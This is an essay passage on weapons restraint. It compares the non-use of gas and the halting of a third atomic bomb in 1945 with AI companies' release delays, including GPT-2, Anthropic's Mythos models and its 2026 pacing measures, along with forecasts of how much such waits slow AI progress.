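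One important difference between gas and the atomic bomb was the default policy. Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if an enemy used it first, so anyone who wanted to use it had to persuade the president to abandon that promise. The United States already planned to use the bomb, so its opponents had to persuade the president to intervene. Gas killed no Japanese in the summer of 1945, although officials had talked about it far more openly and for much longer than the bomb.

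The comparison between gas and the atomic bomb isn't perfect. Gas would have been most useful during the invasion, which never took place, and some officers were preparing to ask to use it. Leaders also expected much more from the bomb. Still, fear of retaliation was weak in both cases, so it can't explain why the United States used only the bomb.

### How Truman stopped the third bomb

On 10 August, the day Japan's conditional offer of surrender reached Washington, the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule. Wellerstein (2020), in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*, writes that Los Alamos scientists were working around the clock and expected to ship the bomb's last parts on 12 or 13 August. The factories could supply material for almost three and a half bombs a month, and a new design that combined uranium and plutonium was expected to allow more. The order of 25 July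 already covered all of these bombs.

Marshall's handwritten note added a requirement that the president approve the use of the next atomic bomb. It is unclear exactly when he wrote it, but Groves telephoned Oppenheimer the next day and told him not to ship the plutonium core. Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but Wellerstein finds that he was doing everything he could to have the next bomb ready and belonged to a group of generals pressing for another attack.

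Historians disagree about why Truman held back a third atomic bomb. Some think he worried that it would disrupt the surrender talks. Others accept the reason he gave his cabinet, that he could not bear more killing on that scale, though the only record of his words is Henry Wallace's diary. He could have had both motives. He had also just learned that officers on Tinian could destroy a city without telling him.

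The pressure to use more atomic bombs continued after the halt. On 10 August General Spaatz recommended Tokyo as the next target, because he thought the effect on government officials there mattered more than the amount of destruction. LeMay asked for facilities on Okinawa to assemble atomic bombs. By 13 August Stimson thought shipments to Tinian should perhaps resume, and Marshall was wondering whether to drop the bombs one by one or save about a dozen for the invasion. One of Groves's staff reported that the third bomb was "ready to be shipped—waiting on order now."

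On 14 August, with no acceptable answer from Japan, Truman told a British diplomat that he had "no alternative" but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo. News of the surrender arrived a few hours later. Truman's horror at the killing delayed a third bombing by days and might not have prevented it. Conventional raids also continued, and hundreds of American bombers attacked Japan that same day. The rule that the military needed the president's permission to use atomic bombs lasted. Under the earlier order, the third bomb would probably have gone to Tinian on 12 or 13 August, and nobody in Washington would have had to approve its use.

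### Presidential control and Korea

A 1946 law gave atomic weapons to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and in July 1948 Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, recorded Truman telling the officials who had asked for them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was for wiping out women, children and unarmed people. These words are hard to reconcile with Truman's diary of July 1945, which called the bomb's target purely military, unless his understanding had changed.

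The Korean War tested this control. In November 1950 Chinese armies drove the American-led forces back from the north of Korea. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. On 30 November Truman told reporters that there had always been "active consideration" of using the bomb and that the commander in the field would be in charge of the weapons, which was roughly the arrangement of July 1945. The White House corrected him within hours, stating that only the president could authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was alarmed enough to fly to Washington.

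In April 1951 Truman sent nuclear weapons to the Pacific in Air Force custody and, within days, dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. According to Ross's summary of Wellerstein's explanation, Truman gave the military a few bombs in an unspoken exchange for its support over the dismissal. The transfer ended civilians' sole custody of the weapons, but only Truman could order their use.

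American leaders had many reasons not to use the atomic bomb in Korea. Planners found few targets worth using one on, and they wanted to keep the stockpile for a possible war in Europe. Allies objected to its use. If a bomb had failed to stop the Chinese army, other countries might also have feared the weapon less. Truman was also revolted by the bomb, but because there were so many other reasons not to use it, the case isn't evidence that revulsion alone would have been enough to stop him.

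Eisenhower is a better test of the moral explanation than Truman, because he did not share Truman's revulsion. At a meeting on 31 March 1953, he and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that somehow they had to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons." This suggests that the taboo did constrain them, but through the opinions of allies and the public rather than through their own beliefs.

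### Would the public mind?

If the nuclear taboo depends on public opinion, polls should reveal it. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by asking Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory, and that the president could destroy it with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Both attacks would kill about 1,000 civilians. When each had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about 51 per cent preferred the nuclear strike, and more than three-quarters said they would approve if the president had already ordered it.

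Sagan and Valentino recreated a choice like that of 1945 in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran had started a war and the United States could either fight on to Tehran, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb. Raising the number of civilian deaths to two million reduced this only to about 48 per cent. When conventional bombs were used to kill the same 100,000 people, about 67 per cent preferred the bombing to the ground war. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of how much people minded the nuclear weapon itself, as opposed to the killing.

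These results are strong evidence against an unconditional taboo among the American public, but weaker evidence about leaders, who have to live with the consequences and hear from allies. The surveys also gave people a prepared nuclear option and asked them to compare it with one alternative. Tannenwald argues in part that officials stopped proposing nuclear options, and a survey that supplies one can't test that.

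### The weapons nobody remembers

Far more has been written about Hiroshima than about the unused anthrax cattle cakes, which few people have heard of. If we test the claim that powerful weapons get used once built on only the examples that come to mind, we will therefore find too much support for it. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the outcome of a case affects whether we hear about it. Secrecy makes the bias worse, because an unused weapon may stay classified for decades or leave hardly any records.

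Whether powerful weapons get used once built also depends on what one counts. The claim holds fairly well for broad types of weapon: armies have used gas, nerve agents, germs and atomic bombs in war, though never a hydrogen bomb. The record is mixed on whether owners use such weapons in the wars they fight. The claim looks absurd if one counts individual weapons, since governments have built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads and used two in war.

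The record is also biased in the other direction. A large nuclear war might leave few people to study it, so anyone studying the record is likely to find a long period without one. Eighty years of non-use is evidence that restraint is possible, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. The record supports only the claim that a new weapon is most likely to be used when, as in August 1945, its owner is at war, the enemy can't retaliate in kind and nobody has set a rule against using it.

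### GPT-2

AI developers have also held models back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

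Some researchers called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and others thought it set a useful precedent while the stakes were low. By August two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to make. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, but the capability stayed scarce for only about six. Groups with far fewer resources than OpenAI could copy GPT-2 from a published description, which nobody could have done with a plutonium bomb.

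### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

The longest recent release delay that a company has described in detail is that of Anthropic's Mythos models, which are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Dario Amodei said in a public reply to a critic that the company first had such models in February 2026 (reported by Constantin, 2026, in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). It made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards.

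Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to Project Glasswing, a programme whose launch partners were to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised to share what it learned with the industry. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, after up to $100 million in free credits. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card (its report on a model's abilities and risks) without also selling the model commercially.

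In June the company released the model in two versions, one for the public and one for a small group of trusted users, which nobody could have done with an atomic bomb. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that anyone could use Fable 5, but that safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for security specialists and infrastructure providers.

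The delay gave software makers time to start repairing flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws that the makers didn't know about. This head start was temporary. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Amodei estimated that waiting had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

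This is Amodei's own defence of his company, and safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, well under half the price of the preview, so the earlier model may have been too expensive to run for everyone. Unlike tabun, Mythos Preview was in use while it was held back. Selected customers were working with it, and Anthropic could use it too.

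The government was also able to stop the model. According to announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 was temporarily unavailable after its launch. Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations once the government had lifted export controls and given its approval. The government's review of new models is voluntary, but export controls evidently gave officials some power over who could use this one.

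### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei announced several further delays on 30 November. News reports conflated some of them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) instead applies them to the pretraining (the main phase of training) of a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.

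Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, were not good enough for them. The pause has no end date and, of these measures, is the closest to holding back a finished weapon. The company also said it had delayed full internal deployment of one model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. If so, Anthropic was able to restrict a new model internally even though its staff depended on new models. Amodei did not name the model or say how long the limits lasted.

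The last measure is an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates this. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If the company repeats the 14-day wait with each new model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all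 office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay AI that far exceeds human abilities by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they aren't independent support for it. Nobody has yet automated AI research, and any model of how it would unfold depends heavily on guesses. But the reason the effect is modest doesn't depend on the exact numbers. During a wait, researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued, in an earlier essay, would greatly reduce the danger.

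The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if we are six generations of models away from losing control, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. Häggström also thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay unconditionally, whereas Anthropic will adopt the longer waits only if its rivals do. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questioned Amodei's strategy of leading the industry to set an example on safety, because the leader also sets the pace of the race.

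A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks refining those models. Outsiders can't rule this out without the company's original schedule. Anthropic's staff reassignments are harder to explain as publicity. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

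Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. Investors evidently did not punish the company for waiting, though one might have expected them to from the argument about accountability pressure. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been responding less to the delay than to rumours the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

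### Conditions that AI lacks

Fear of retaliation, the strongest restraint on gas and nuclear weapons, is almost entirely missing from AI releases. If Anthropic releases a model, OpenAI can punish it with a release of its own only by taking its customers. Germany had a reason to keep its gas in storage because its rival had a similar weapon, whereas an AI developer whose rival has a similar model has a reason to hurry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter signed by AI company employees, describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Governments might threaten to retaliate for a cyberattack carried out with AI, but this could restrain the attacker and would hardly restrain the company that sold the model.

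Lack of value won't hold frontier models back either. Gas was a poor substitute for explosives, whereas a new model is usually better than the old one at most of what customers want. However, AI companies do have an acceptable alternative in the models they already sell. American commanders in Korea also had an alternative, conventional weapons, which made it easier to do without the atomic bomb.

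Moral prohibitions work best when the line is obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can keep a simple rule like "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Most of the lines that AI companies draw are more like "some gas". Nobody outside Anthropic can tell when its classifiers have become good enough, and reasonable people inside might disagree about it. A ban on publishing the weights of certain models or a fixed waiting period would be much clearer. The 14-day wait may be valuable mainly because it is a clear rule that others could copy and lengthen.

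Even with a clear rule, companies and countries need a way to check whether others are keeping it. A gas attack leaves victims and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so each side knew whether the other was holding back. A company that uses a new model internally leaves no such sign. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access", and they might be able to confirm that it observes the 14 days. If its competitors don't let anyone in, Anthropic will have to rely on their word that they are keeping the rule.

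The military culture Legro describes has a partial equivalent in AI companies. They exist to build and sell models, much as the air forces of 1945 existed to bomb, and their staff take pride in being first. But some staff also take pride in caution, and Anthropic recruits people on that basis. If Legro is right, who a company promotes may predict its restraint better than its promises do. Anthropic's transfer of senior staff to safety work could matter more than the six weeks, if they stay there and have a say in releases.

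Truman's rule of 10 August required permission from someone outside the organisation that built the atomic bomb and wanted to use it. AI has no full counterpart to this rule. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei paused general releases and can also resume them. He has proposed that the government should be able to block both releases and internal use, which would be closer to Truman's rule. Someone outside the company would then have to consider whether to proceed, but that person could still say yes, as Truman was about to do on 14 August by ordering the atomic bombing of Tokyo.
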